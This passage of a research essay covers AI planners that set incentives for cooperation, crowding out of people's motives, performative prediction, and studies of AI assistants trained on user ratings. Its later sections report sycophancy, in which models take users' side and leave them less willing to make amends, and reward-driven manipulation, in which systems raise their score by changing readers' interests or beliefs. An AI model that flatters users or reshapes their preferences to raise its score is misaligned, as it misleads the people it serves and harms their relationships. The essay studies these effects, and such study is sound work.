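| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1 | 0.004% | 98.7% | 0.48% |
| Chicken | 1 − 1.5*q* | 3.7% | 99.0% | 53.8% |
| Stag Hunt | 2*q* − 1 | 0.004% | 99.1% | 99.6% |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores 1 point less by cooperating, whatever the other player does, so learners drift back to defecting without the planner. In Chicken, cooperating is the better choice only while the other player cooperates less than two thirds of the time, so near-universal cooperation can't last. Runs also varied widely around the average of 53.8 percent. In the Stag Hunt, cooperating is the better choice when the other player cooperates more than half the time. The learners started at 25 percent and would have ended up defecting, but they no longer needed the planner once it had pushed them past half.

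The Prisoner's Dilemma result shows that a planner can still be needed when it does very little. At first the planner rewarded cooperation. When cooperation became common, it switched to punishing defection. Because defection was rare, this required less intervention, and the total rewards and penalties fell towards zero. But only the threat of a penalty made cooperation worthwhile for the pair, and cooperation collapsed without it.

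This collapse is not crowding out, which would leave people less cooperative than others who never had a planner. The learners had no motive to cooperate in the first place, and they returned to roughly where they would have been without a planner. The Stag Hunt result is likewise not crowding in, because the learners had only come to expect cooperation from each other. The planner also had exact information about the learners' payoffs and how they adjusted. When it had to estimate these, cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma reached only 61.3 percent, even with the planner on.

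### Behaviour without the planner

The systems maximised different things, and players spent different lengths of time with them. Only Baumann and colleagues ran a phase designed to show what happened afterwards.

| System | What it maximised | Time under the planner | Test after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koster and colleagues, investment game | Votes | 10 rounds, and up to 4 more | None |
| Balaguer and colleagues, investment game | Votes | 10 rounds in the final test, then a further game for the winner | None |
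| Koster and colleagues, shared pool | Total money players kept | 40 rounds, or about 80 in one experiment | None |
| McKee and colleagues, network | Players' earnings and quality of recommendations | 15 rounds | None |
| Zheng and colleagues, simulated economy | Social welfare | 10 simulated tax years | None, and motives are fixed |
| Baumann and colleagues, artificial learners | Combined payoff, less a charge for rewards | 4,000 rounds | 4,000 rounds |

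Democratic AI came close to a withdrawal test. Every session began with ten rounds without a referee, in which players shared the fund equally, and these give a baseline level of cooperation for each group. But no rounds without a referee followed the AI's rule, and the last four rounds used the referee that won the vote.

Even so, the existing data may allow a rough test. When the AI's rule competed with the strict egalitarian rule, half of the groups played under the AI's rule first. They then played ten rounds effectively without a referee, because the strict egalitarian referee left the equal shares unchanged. If ten rounds under the AI's rule had weakened their motives, they should have contributed less in those later rounds than groups that had not yet played under it. The main results combine the two orders, so they can't show whether this happened.

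Experience could distort the comparison, because groups that played under the AI's rule first had played ten more rounds when they began equal sharing, and contributions under equal sharing tend to fall with experience. A third set of groups that had equal sharing throughout would control for this.

The shared pool is harder to test because someone always has to decide who gets what. Researchers could replace the AI planner with equal offers and compare those groups with groups that had equal offers from the start. But nearly all games with equal offers collapse anyway, so any extra loss would be visible only in the first few rounds after the change.

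Tacchetti and colleagues wrote in 2025 that this research was still largely at the proof-of-concept stage and that its practitioners did not consider AI-designed policies ready for real-world use. They were writing about social and economic policy, not about companies that use machine learning to choose which customers or workers get a discount or bonus. Such a company may deal with the same people for years and can keep adjusting its offers throughout.

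## What happens when a planner keeps adjusting the incentive

A planner that keeps adjusting an incentive can hold cooperation steady while people's motive to cooperate falls. The experiments with AI planners were too short to show whether this happens in practice, but a small illustrative model shows the conditions under which it would. The model's numbers are not estimates.

### A loss that steady cooperation hides

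Let measured cooperation be

*c* = *m* + *a* × *s*

where *m* is the motive, *s* is the incentive and *a* is how much cooperation each unit of incentive adds. Suppose *m* starts at 0.6, so people would cooperate at a level of 0.6 with no incentive, and *a* is 0.5. A planner that wants 0.8 sets the incentive at 0.4, which adds the missing 0.2.

Now suppose the incentive lowers the motive by *d* × *s* each period, with *d* at 0.1. After one period the motive has fallen by 0.04, and cooperation would fall to 0.76. The planner raises the incentive to 0.48 to make up the difference, and the larger incentive lowers the motive by more in the next period. The incentive is multiplied by 1 + *d*/*a* each time, which here is an increase of 20 percent.

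The table shows this case and two others. Cooperation is 0.80 in every row.

| Period | Incentive, no recovery | Motive, no recovery | Incentive, with recovery | Motive, with recovery | Incentive, crowding in | Motive, crowding in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.67 |
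| 3 | 0.69 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| 4 | 0.83 | 0.39 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.16 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.73 |

Without recovery, the motive halves in five periods and the incentive grows to two and a half times its starting size. If the planner then removed the incentive, cooperation would drop to 0.30, half its level before the incentive began. If the planner kept raising it instead, the motive would be gone by period 8, and cooperation would depend entirely on an incentive of 1.6.

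A planner that left the incentive at 0.4 would notice the problem sooner. After five periods the motive would be 0.40 and cooperation would have fallen to 0.60, no better than with no incentive. Adjusting the incentive hides this decline and speeds up the loss of the motive.

Motives may also recover. Suppose that each period, the motive regains a fraction *r* of what it has lost so far. For each unit of motive that people lose, the planner adds 1/*a* units of incentive, which removes a further *d*/*a* units of motive every period. The spiral therefore stops only if *r* is greater than *d*/*a*, or 0.2 in this example. Even then, the motive runs out before the spiral stops unless *r* is above about 0.27. With *r* at 0.4, the incentive settles at 0.8 and the motive at 0.4.

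The spiral reverses under crowding in, when the incentive strengthens the motive. If it does so at the same rate, with *d* at −0.1, the planner can cut the incentive by 20 percent each period. As the motive approaches 0.8, the incentive becomes unnecessary.

The spiral depends on each period under the incentive doing new damage. If the incentive removed 0.1 of the motive only once, as in categorical crowding out, the planner would raise the incentive to 0.6 and could leave it there. There is little evidence that the damage accumulates. For the Swedish vaccination payment, *d* seems to have been close to zero. The Swiss workplace experiments found a loss that outlasted the incentive, but they can't show whether the loss would have kept growing.

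### Planners who allow for crowding out

Bowles and Hwang (2007), in *Social Preferences and Public Economics*, showed that a planner's goal determines whether it should use less of an incentive it knows will weaken motives. They compared a naive planner, who assumes that incentives don't affect motives, with a sophisticated one, who knows how much crowding out to expect. In their model, the motive depends only on the current subsidy, so it does not spiral downward.

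Their first planner must meet a target, such as getting a certain share of the population to train in first aid. The necessary subsidy is

*s* = (cost − benefit − motive) / (1 + *δ*)

where the three terms in brackets describe the last person the planner needs to persuade, and *δ* is the change in motive caused by each unit of subsidy. Suppose an extra hour of training costs this person 10, and the person's own benefit and motive together are worth 6. A naive planner offers 4. If *δ* is −0.2, each unit of subsidy is worth only 0.8 to the person, so a sophisticated planner offers 5. Crowding out therefore calls for a larger incentive, unless *δ* is −1 or lower. In that case the subsidy does no good at any size, and the planner should drop it.

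A naive planner who kept raising the subsidy until enough people trained would also arrive at 5, but wouldn't learn why 4 had failed. Trial and error can find an incentive that meets a target without showing that crowding out has occurred.

The second planner weighs the practical benefits of contributions against their costs. Crowding out now has two opposing effects. Each unit of subsidy achieves less, which is a reason to use less of it. But people also contribute less, and since contributing gets harder the more a person does, the next contribution comes cheaper and is more worth encouraging. In a simple version of the model, the best subsidy is

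*s* = (1 + *δ*)*K* / (*t* + (1 + *δ*)²)

Here *K* is how much more a contribution is worth to other people than the contributor's motive already reflects, and *t* is how quickly the cost of running the subsidy rises. With *K* at 10 and *δ* at −0.5, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of running the subsidy | Naive planner | Sophisticated planner |
|---|---|---|
| Low (*t* = 0.1) | 9.1 | 14.3 |
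| High (*t* = 1) | 5 | 4 |

When the subsidy is cheap to run, the planner who understands crowding out uses more of it.

The third planner also counts the satisfaction people get from acting on their values. When incentives crowd out those values, this planner always sets a smaller incentive than a naive one would, because the subsidy works less well and also reduces that satisfaction.

An AI system scored on measured cooperation is most like the planner with a target, because it gets no credit for preserving people's motives. Even if it could predict crowding out perfectly, it might respond with a bigger incentive. Better knowledge would protect those motives only if the system's score also counted them, or if larger incentives cost too much.

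### How training can leave crowding out unnoticed

Bowles and Hwang's naive planner wrongly believes that people's motives are fixed. Training can lead a learning system to act as if they were, even if it has no beliefs about motives.

A system can erode the motive it relies on when it is scored too soon. In the model, the damage from one period's incentive shows up only in the next period, so a system scored on one period at a time has no reason to avoid it. In the next period, the system simply starts from the weaker motive and must reach 0.8 again.

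The simulated people used in training can cause the same problem. Suppose researchers record how people respond to incentives between 0 and 0.4 in the first period, then train networks to imitate them. The networks correctly learn that first-period cooperation is 0.6 plus half the incentive. A planner could be trained on these networks for millions of rounds, and in every round an incentive of 0.4 would keep cooperation at 0.80, though real people's cooperation would fall to 0.60 within five periods.

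Tacchetti and colleagues warn that imitations of people's behaviour also fail to capture when a whole group shifts from one pattern to another, as when telephones spread quickly once enough people had one. Cooperation among conditional cooperators can collapse in a similar way. Researchers can instead try to infer what people want and predict their behaviour from that. But Tacchetti and colleagues note that this method usually assumes people are self-interested, which would leave out the social preferences that an incentive might weaken.

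Retraining the imitations on newer data improves their accuracy but may not reduce crowding out. The new imitations would correctly show that people now cooperate less without an incentive, but they might not show that the planner's earlier incentives were the cause, so the planner would offer a larger incentive. This would produce the spiral in the table, with cooperation slightly below target because each set of imitations is a little out of date.

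Another problem is that if the planner and the people adapt at similar speeds, the planner's rule always suits how people used to behave. Tacchetti and colleagues compare this to two pedestrians who collide because both step aside in the same direction. One solution is to train in nested loops. Simulated people adapt fully to one rule in a fast inner loop, and the planner changes the rule only in a slower outer loop, after seeing the responses of many groups.

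Nested training could teach a planner about crowding out within the inner loop. But each loop starts with new simulated people whose motives are intact. If the loop lasts 40 rounds and the motive takes 400 to erode, the loss will never appear in the planner's training.

In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) are more concerned about planners and people adapting at different speeds. Developers can update an AI system within days, while people's skills, routines and norms change over weeks, months or years, so people may seem not to have changed between updates. Trivedi and colleagues argue that the harder a system exploits a pattern in people's behaviour, the sooner people adapt and the pattern disappears.

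Trivedi and colleagues argue that even a better system couldn't reliably predict how people adapt, because using it on a large scale creates situations with no precedent, people respond to the predictions themselves, and there are too many people and institutions to model together. These are good reasons to doubt that any system could foresee every response. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it could foresee crowding out, which researchers have studied for decades and can describe in a few lines of algebra. Measuring *d* and *r* for the people concerned is harder.

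### Retraining on people who have already changed

Computer scientists have studied a similar spiral in which the system makes forecasts instead of offering incentives. If a navigation app predicts that a road will be quiet and sends drivers down it, they can fill the road with traffic and make the forecast wrong. Developers usually respond to such failures by retraining the system on new data. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) worked out when repeated retraining settles on a stable model and whether that model is a good one.

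One example from Perdomo and colleagues is a coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. Suppose the forecast chance of heads is 0.5 + *θ* and the true chance is 0.7 + 0.2*θ*. A forecaster who ignores this feedback sets *θ* at 0.2 and predicts 70 percent, but the true chance becomes 74 percent. After retraining, the forecast is 74 percent and the true chance is 74.8 percent. With more retraining, both soon approach 75 percent, where the forecast stops changing. The researchers call such a forecast performatively stable.

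The forecaster can achieve a smaller error than the stable forecast gives by predicting 83 percent, which raises the true chance to about 77 percent. The forecast is then too high, but the coin has become more predictable, so the average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183. A system that took full account of its effect on the coin would therefore exaggerate.

In the incentive model, a planner that has settled at an incentive of 0.8 is also stable. It meets its target and has no reason to change anything, yet people have lost a third of their motive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026), a survey of later research, explains that such a point can be misleading because developers can check that a system is stable just by retraining it on the data it produces, but they can't check that it is the best available without knowing how people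 would respond to every alternative. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows that a stable point can be far from the best one and identifies conditions under which developers can search for the best one directly.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles if people react weakly enough to changes in the system. For a system that minimises squared error, this means that a change in the forecast must move the outcome by less than the forecast moved. If people react more strongly, retraining can go back and forth forever. Like *r* > *d*/*a* in the incentive model, this condition limits how strongly the planner's corrections feed back on themselves.

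But this theory assumes that people have no memory. The same system always produces the same behaviour, whatever came before it, so a constant incentive could not gradually wear down a motive. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) added memory by letting behaviour depend on both the current system and previous behaviour.

One of their examples shows how much this matters. In each round the outcome is

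new outcome = 1 + *ε* × previous outcome + *ε* × forecast

and retraining sets the forecast equal to the previous outcome. With *ε* at 0.6 and no memory, meaning no middle term, each change in the forecast is 60 percent as large as the last, and retraining settles at 2.5. With memory, each change is 20 percent larger than the last. Starting from an outcome of 1, the next three are 2.2, 3.64 and about 5.4. Retraining settles only if *ε* is below one half.

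Brown and colleagues also studied a slower method, in which developers wait for people to settle before retraining. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes another, which limits how much the system can change each time. Either method can keep a system from overreacting to temporary changes, but neither would help in the example with *ε* at 0.6, which has no stable forecast to reach. In the incentive model without recovery, slower adjustment would only delay the loss, though cooperation would dip visibly between adjustments.

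*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) allows for more complicated kinds of memory than earlier work. It analyses cases in which people's behaviour can depend on every system they have encountered, with no assumption about how. The theory can therefore include people whose motives erode, but it doesn't show whether real people's motives do.

### Systems that score higher by changing people

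So far the planner has damaged motives by accident. It could also learn to change people because doing so raises its score. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a system learns to do this. Its example is a news service scored on how well it predicts what readers will click. The service can raise its score by predicting better or by making readers more predictable.

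A system that maximizes only its immediate score gains nothing by changing readers, because the benefit comes later. Krueger and colleagues found that the way developers train the system can undo this protection. They tested this with a game that a learner plays against its own past choices. Cooperating lowers the learner's score by half a point now and raises it by one point in the next round. A learner that maximizes only its current-round score should never cooperate, even though always cooperating would score better in the long run.

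Standard learners behaved this way. The researchers then added an outer loop that trained many learners side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20 percent with copies of the best 20 percent. Many learners then cooperated, even though the score was calculated as before. Those that had cooperated earlier were receiving the benefit by the time the outer loop compared them, so it kept them.

Q-learning, a common method, cooperated persistently in three of five runs even without an outer loop. Its current choice usually matched its previous one, so cooperation coincided with high scores. Developers therefore have to test whether a system is really short-sighted.

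Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service in which reading about a topic increased readers' interest in it, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. With the outer loop, the service became accurate sooner. Readers' interests changed faster and further, and the mix of readers changed faster, but only among systems that were more than 60 percent accurate. Less accurate systems changed readers less with the outer loop than without it. The researchers built these influences into the simulation, so the result shows that an outer loop can amplify them but doesn't show that the same happens in real news services.

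To prevent this, the researchers tried moving learners between copies of the environment so that none benefited from its own earlier choices. This worked well in the game, although some small groups of learners still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. It did not work well in the news simulation.

A company that tests several versions of a bonus scheme and keeps the one that did best over the past month is running a similar outer loop. Even if each version is designed only to win today's cooperation, the company's choice may favour one that changes people. The change could be for the better, because a version that strengthened motives would also do well by the end of the month. In the game, the unintended behaviour was to give up something now for a better result later, and a planner must do the same to protect a motive.

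### When a longer view protects motives

In the incentive model, scoring planners over a longer period leads them to protect people's motives only if losing those motives would at some point lower the score. If the score is measured cooperation alone and the incentive can grow without limit, the planner scores 0.8 every period, however little motive is left, so a longer horizon makes no difference.

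This would change if the incentive couldn't exceed 1. Cooperation would stay at 0.80 through period 5, then fall to 0.70, 0.60 and 0.50 over the next three periods, ending below its original level without any incentive. The fall wouldn't affect the score of a planner evaluated over five periods, but a planner evaluated over twenty would have good reason to avoid it.

Deducting points from the planner's score for each unit of incentive has a similar effect. If the deduction is 0.3 points per unit, the incentive looks worthwhile in the first period, when the planner scores 0.68 with it and 0.60 without it. Over six periods the planner is barely ahead, and from the seventh it is behind.

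*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines such trade-offs for AI systems that can change what people want. In one example, clickbait gets more clicks now but makes users trust the recommendations less, so a system chooses it when planning only one step ahead but not when planning further ahead. YouTube explored longer planning horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

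But with a longer horizon, harmful influence can also raise a system's total score. In another of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a user called Bob. He dislikes the first, which scores −100, but it makes him a believer, and each later one scores 100. From the third step onwards, the gains outweigh the initial loss. Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for cases where a person's preferences can change once and never change back. If the system's long-run average score after the change is higher than the best it could achieve without it, then over a long enough horizon the system scores higher by causing the change.

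The same comparison applies to the incentive model. When the motive has run out, the planner needs an incentive of 1.6. At a cost of 0.3 per unit, it scores 0.32 each period, much less than the 0.60 it would get by never offering an incentive. At a cost of 0.1 per unit, it scores 0.64, slightly more than 0.60, so a far-sighted planner would find it worthwhile to use up people's motive.

Continuing an incentive can also be rational once it has damaged the motive. At a cost of 0.3 per unit, a planner that stopped in period 5 would score 0.30 from then on if the motive didn't recover, while one that kept cooperation at 0.8 would never score below 0.32. A patient planner that would never have started the incentive might therefore continue one inherited from an impatient planner.

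A planner may even look more useful as people come to depend on it. Suppose its owner judges it by how far cooperation would fall if someone switched it off. At the start, cooperation would fall by 0.2, to 0.6. Five periods later, it would fall by 0.5. The planner now seems more than twice as valuable, although cooperation hasn't risen and people are less willing to cooperate without it.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that no choice of horizon removes every reason for a system to influence people. They also compare eight ways of deciding which of a person's changing preferences the system should serve. Each either allows influence that people might not want or makes the system so cautious that it can do little. Bowles and Hwang's planners must similarly decide whether a person's values should count in their own right.

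Designers can also build into a system the assumption that an action's effects wear off. *Non-Stationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (2017) proposed a learning method for choosing among actions that lose their effect with repeated use and regain it after a rest. *Power Constrained Nonstationary Bandits with Habituation and Recovery Dynamics* (Li, Mintz and colleagues, 2025) developed a version for health apps, where frequent reminders to exercise may stop working. On data from a physical activity trial and a bipolar disorder trial, this version chose actions better than existing methods.

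This shows that a planner can learn to hold back when using an action now would make it less effective later. But crowding out is a different problem from people starting to ignore a reminder. In the incentive model, crowding out is a fall in *m*, the motive, while the reminder's loss of effect is a fall in *a*. A system that tracked only *a* might pause reminders until people responded to them again, yet fail to detect that people exercised less on days without one.

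## AI assistants trained on user approval and the motive to make amends

An AI assistant may weaken people's motive to make amends without offering them a reward. Companies train assistants such as ChatGPT partly on users' approval, and users tend to approve of answers that take their side. In experiments, people who discussed a conflict with an assistant that took their side were less willing to make amends than people whose assistant criticised them, and they rated the assistant's answers higher.

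### How ratings train an assistant

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT. A model first learns from examples of good answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, it writes answers to a prompt, each answer gets a score, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. Clicks on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons can show whether users like an answer.

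People can't rate every answer a model writes in training, so developers often train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. This preference model then scores the first model's answers.

The effect of user ratings depends on how much weight they get. In an invented example, someone asks whether they were wrong to miss a friend's wedding. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the developer's own standards and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.8. If ratings make up 20 percent of the total, the frank answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.64. If they make up half, the flattering answer does, 0.70 to 0.65. A developer who gives ratings too much weight could therefore train a model to flatter users without intending to.

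A planner who pays for blood donations rewards the act they want. By contrast, users of an AI assistant reward it by rating its answers, and training on those ratings changes the assistant. The assistant then expresses approval of users whether or not they have behaved well.

### How often models take the user's side

Researchers call excessive agreement or flattery by an AI model sycophancy. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) measured it in eleven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and other developers. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, reported that the models affirmed users' actions about 50 percent more often than people did. The version that *Science* published in March 2026 (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the figure as 49 percent.

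The measure was

endorsement rate = answers that approve / (answers that approve + answers that disapprove)

and the researchers applied it to three sets of text. On about 3,000 general requests for advice, human advisers approved of the user's action 39 percent of the time, and the models' average was 48 points higher. The headline figure therefore seems to mean percentage points, which makes the gap larger than "49 percent more often" suggests.

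The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose 2,000 posts where the top-voted comment said yes, and the models sided with the writer in 51 percent of them. The human rate is zero because of how the posts were chosen, so any response that sides with the writer counts as flattery. The third set contained more than 6,000 statements about potentially harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47 percent.

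The formula leaves out neutral answers and those that only imply approval, because human annotators could not reliably tell the two apart. When the researchers counted explicit approval as a share of all answers to the general requests, nine of the eleven models still approved more often than the human advisers, and two approved less often. The human advice came from newspaper columnists and popular Reddit comments, and may be blunter than a friend's advice.

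### Flattery and the willingness to apologise

To test how flattery affects people, Cheng and colleagues gave each of 804 American adults one of four conflicts from the Reddit forum and asked them to imagine being the person at fault. Each participant read an AI answer that either defended that person or agreed with the forum that they were wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they should apologise, do something to make things better and change something about themselves. The researchers averaged the three ratings to measure willingness to repair the conflict.

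In a second experiment, another 800 people recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an AI model over eight exchanges. The researchers had instructed the model to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

| Difference when the AI took the user's side | Imagined conflict | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Willingness to repair | −28% | −10% |
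| Belief in being right | +62% | +25% |
| Rated quality of the answers | +9% | +9% |
| Willingness to use the AI again | +13% | +13% |

These are percentages of an average score, not of people. In the real conflicts, willingness to repair was about half a point lower on the seven-point scale, and the quality rating was about half a point higher. The effect on repair was roughly three times as large for imagined conflicts, where participants had no history with the other person and only one AI answer to consider.

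The published version adds an experiment in which 801 people read the same kind of answer but were told that either an AI or another person had written it. Flattery reduced their willingness to make amends by 21 percent, and the supposed author made no significant difference. Participants trusted the answers less when they thought an AI had written them, but the answers influenced them just as much.

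The effect may have occurred because the flattering model seldom mentioned how the other person might see things. It did so in fewer than 10 percent of its messages in the live conversations, while the critical model did so much more often.

Participants who imagined a conflict also wrote a message to the other person. Among those who had read a critical answer, 75 percent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read a flattering one. Writing a message is closer to real behaviour than giving a rating, but the instructions asked people to explain why they were in the right or in the wrong, so the messages partly repeat their judgement of who was to blame. Nobody sent the messages, and the researchers did not check whether anyone in the live experiment later apologised.

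The biggest weakness is that every participant got either approval or disapproval, so the results can't show how much of the gap came from flattery making people less willing to apologise and how much from criticism making them more willing. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this and say they had trouble creating a neutral version because readers often took neutral answers as approval. A group that talked to no AI would have helped separate the two effects.

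The critical model was also unlike the assistants people normally use. When the researchers gave the same conversations to OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5, both endorsed users' actions about as often as the flattering version did. The experiments may therefore be better evidence of what users would gain from a blunter assistant than of what they have lost by using current ones.

It's also unclear that every lost apology was a bad thing. Forum readers had judged the imagined characters to be wrong, but the live experiment deliberately used ambiguous conflicts. Nobody established who was at fault in those conflicts, so some participants may have had little to apologise for.

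### From ratings back to training

Cheng and colleagues suggest that these effects could reinforce themselves. Users rate flattering answers higher and developers train models to get higher ratings, so the models become more flattering. Users also trust flattering models more and return to them, which leaves developers little reason to intervene. The experiments tested only some of these links.

| Link | Evidence from Cheng and colleagues |
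|---|---|
| Flattery lowers willingness to repair a conflict | Tested against criticism |
| Users rate flattering answers higher | Tested |
| Users return to a flattering assistant | Tested as an intention only |
| Training on ratings makes models flatter more | Inferred |
| Developers leave flattery alone because it keeps users | Inferred |

The best-known evidence on training comes from an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025. Among other changes, the update added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a new training signal. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after completing the release. OpenAI concluded that the changes together had weakened the main signal that had kept flattery in check, and that user feedback had probably added to the problem. This is the same shift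 in weights as in the wedding example. But the episode doesn't isolate the effect of the ratings, because the update also changed other things, including how the model used its memory of past conversations.

Before the release, the model had done well on standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and decided to trust the users' response, which couldn't reveal a fault that users approved of.

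Data from Claude, an assistant made by Anthropic, are more mixed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, using an AI classifier to find those that could distort a user's beliefs or lead the user to hand over moral judgements and personal decisions to the assistant. Flattering validation was the most common cause of the risk to beliefs. Users gave a thumbs-up to these risky conversations more often than to conversations in general.

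Ratings were much lower when users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. They were higher than average when users had apparently come to believe something false. Users can give a low rating when they notice a harm, but someone wrongly convinced that they owe nobody an apology has no reason to complain. The ratings cover whole conversations from people who chose to give feedback, so they don't show how the same user would have rated a franker answer.

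The researchers also tested whether a preference model passes this bias on. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out harmful answers, had Claude answer each one up to 32 times, and picked the answer that a standard Anthropic preference model scored highest. Picking from more answers selects more strongly for whatever the model scores highly, so if it scored harmful answers higher, their share should have grown with the number of candidates. The share hardly changed in either direction.

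Anthropic had trained this preference model to favour honest and harmless answers as well as helpful ones, which may have offset the bias in users' ratings. The prompts were artificial, and picking the best of 32 answers is a milder test than full training. Still, the result suggests that training on human preferences doesn't always increase flattery, and that the effect depends on what else the developer rewards.

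The claim that developers have little reason to act is too strong. OpenAI released the flattering model because users liked it, which fits the claim, but withdrew it within days. OpenAI and Anthropic have since changed their training or testing to address flattery.

### What this shares with crowding out

Nobody in these experiments offered participants anything for apologising or threatened them for refusing, so the results do not show crowding out in the strict sense.

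The motive to make amends may also be intact. Suppose someone is always willing to apologise when they think they have hurt a friend. If an assistant persuades them that they did nothing wrong, they won't apologise this time, but they are as willing as ever to apologise for a wrong they recognise. Participants became much more convinced that they were right, which suggests that much of the effect worked this way. Researchers could test whether the motive had weakened too by asking the same people about a different conflict in which they were clearly at fault.

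Flattery most resembles the moral disengagement that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, in which a price gives people an excuse to act selfishly. An assistant's approval can also give them an excuse, even without a price.

The stronger similarity is that the outcome the planner measures improved in both cases while an unmeasured motive weakened. In the game played by German students, the high bonus raised contributions but reduced generosity. With a flattering assistant, people gave higher ratings but were less willing to make amends, so a system that maximised ratings would choose flattery.

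The damage from flattery is in one respect harder to detect than the damage from a planner's incentive. When an incentive erodes the motive to cooperate, cooperation eventually falls or the planner has to pay more to maintain it, and either change shows up in the planner's records. But a user's rating of an answer doesn't depend on whether they later apologise to a friend, so their willingness to make amends could disappear without lowering the score.

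### Weeks of flattery, and warnings about it

Cheng and colleagues measured people's intentions right after one exchange or conversation. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) followed 1,364 Americans for three weeks. Most discussed personal problems with a flattering, neutral or challenging AI in 12 sessions, and a control group had no assigned AI.

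After three weeks, people who used the flattering AI were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than people who used the neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They were also almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the AI as from close friends and family. They didn't spend less time with other people, and their intellectual humility was no different. The difference in satisfaction is small and comes from an exploratory measure. The final survey came at the end of the three weeks, so it can't show whether satisfaction recovered once people stopped using the AI.

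The study's main outcomes did not include willingness to make amends, but a related experiment by the same team measured blame and perspective-taking. It compared a flattering AI with a neutral one in 1,099 people who discussed a conflict. After one conversation, the flattering AI had not made people blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that some of the gap in the earlier experiments came from the critical model making people more conciliatory. But blame and perspective-taking differ from readiness to apologise, so this result doesn't overturn the original finding.

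The team also let 500 people try all three kinds of AI without labels. When asked which they would most want to keep talking to, 54.6 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were more likely than others to say it understood them best, but no more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. This supports the link between flattery and approval with a direct choice instead of a rating.

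Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested whether warnings help people resist an AI's flattery. They had 2,610 people talk to a flattering AI about a real conflict. Some saw a banner warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong, and others saw a banner that also said this can harm relationships. Both warnings slightly reduced trust in the AI and willingness to use it again. Neither made people significantly more willing to repair the conflict or less sure that they were right.

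A developer who judged the warnings by trust or repeat use would conclude that they had worked. Approval is therefore an unreliable measure, since it can rise while people become less willing to make amends and fall without that willingness recovering. Everyone in this experiment had a flattering AI, so it doesn't replicate the original effect. The two follow-up papers share authors with the original, and a repeat by an independent team with a neutral group would provide stronger evidence.

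Whether people do what an assistant suggests also matters. *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised AI models, cites an experiment by Luettgau and colleagues in which people reported following an AI's advice on health, careers and relationships after a 20-minute conversation, as well as evidence that people seldom adopt moral advice that the AI justifies badly. Intentions formed in a conversation therefore probably affect some behaviour, but the experiment relies on self-reports and doesn't show how many apologies flattery prevents.

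### Flattery in newer models

Cheng and colleagues tested their eleven models between March and August 2025, and developers have since replaced many of them. This matters more for the estimate of how common flattery is than for the findings on how it affects people, because a flattering answer should have much the same effect whichever model writes it.

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured flattery in real use. From a million conversations in March and April 2026, the company picked out about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Claude flattered the user in 9 percent of them, but in 25 percent of conversations about relationships and 38 percent of those about spirituality. An assistant with a low overall rate of flattery can still flatter often when someone is deciding whether to apologise.

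These figures don't show that flattery has fallen since 2025, because the two studies measured different things. Anthropic's classifier flagged unwillingness to push back and undeserved praise, whereas Cheng and colleagues counted approval of the user's actions and left out neutral answers. Anthropic's figures also cover only Claude, and a Claude model did the grading.

Claude was more likely to flatter users when they pushed back against its answer. It did so in 18 percent of conversations with pushback and 9 percent of those without. Users pushed back most often in conversations about relationships.

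Anthropic used these patterns to write artificial relationship conversations for training. Claude gave two answers to each, and in this part of the training a second copy of Claude scored them against Anthropic's written principles for how Claude should behave, rather than by user approval. Anthropic then used user feedback for testing. It took real conversations that users had shared through the feedback buttons and in which earlier models had flattered them, gave new models the first part of each, and checked how they continued.

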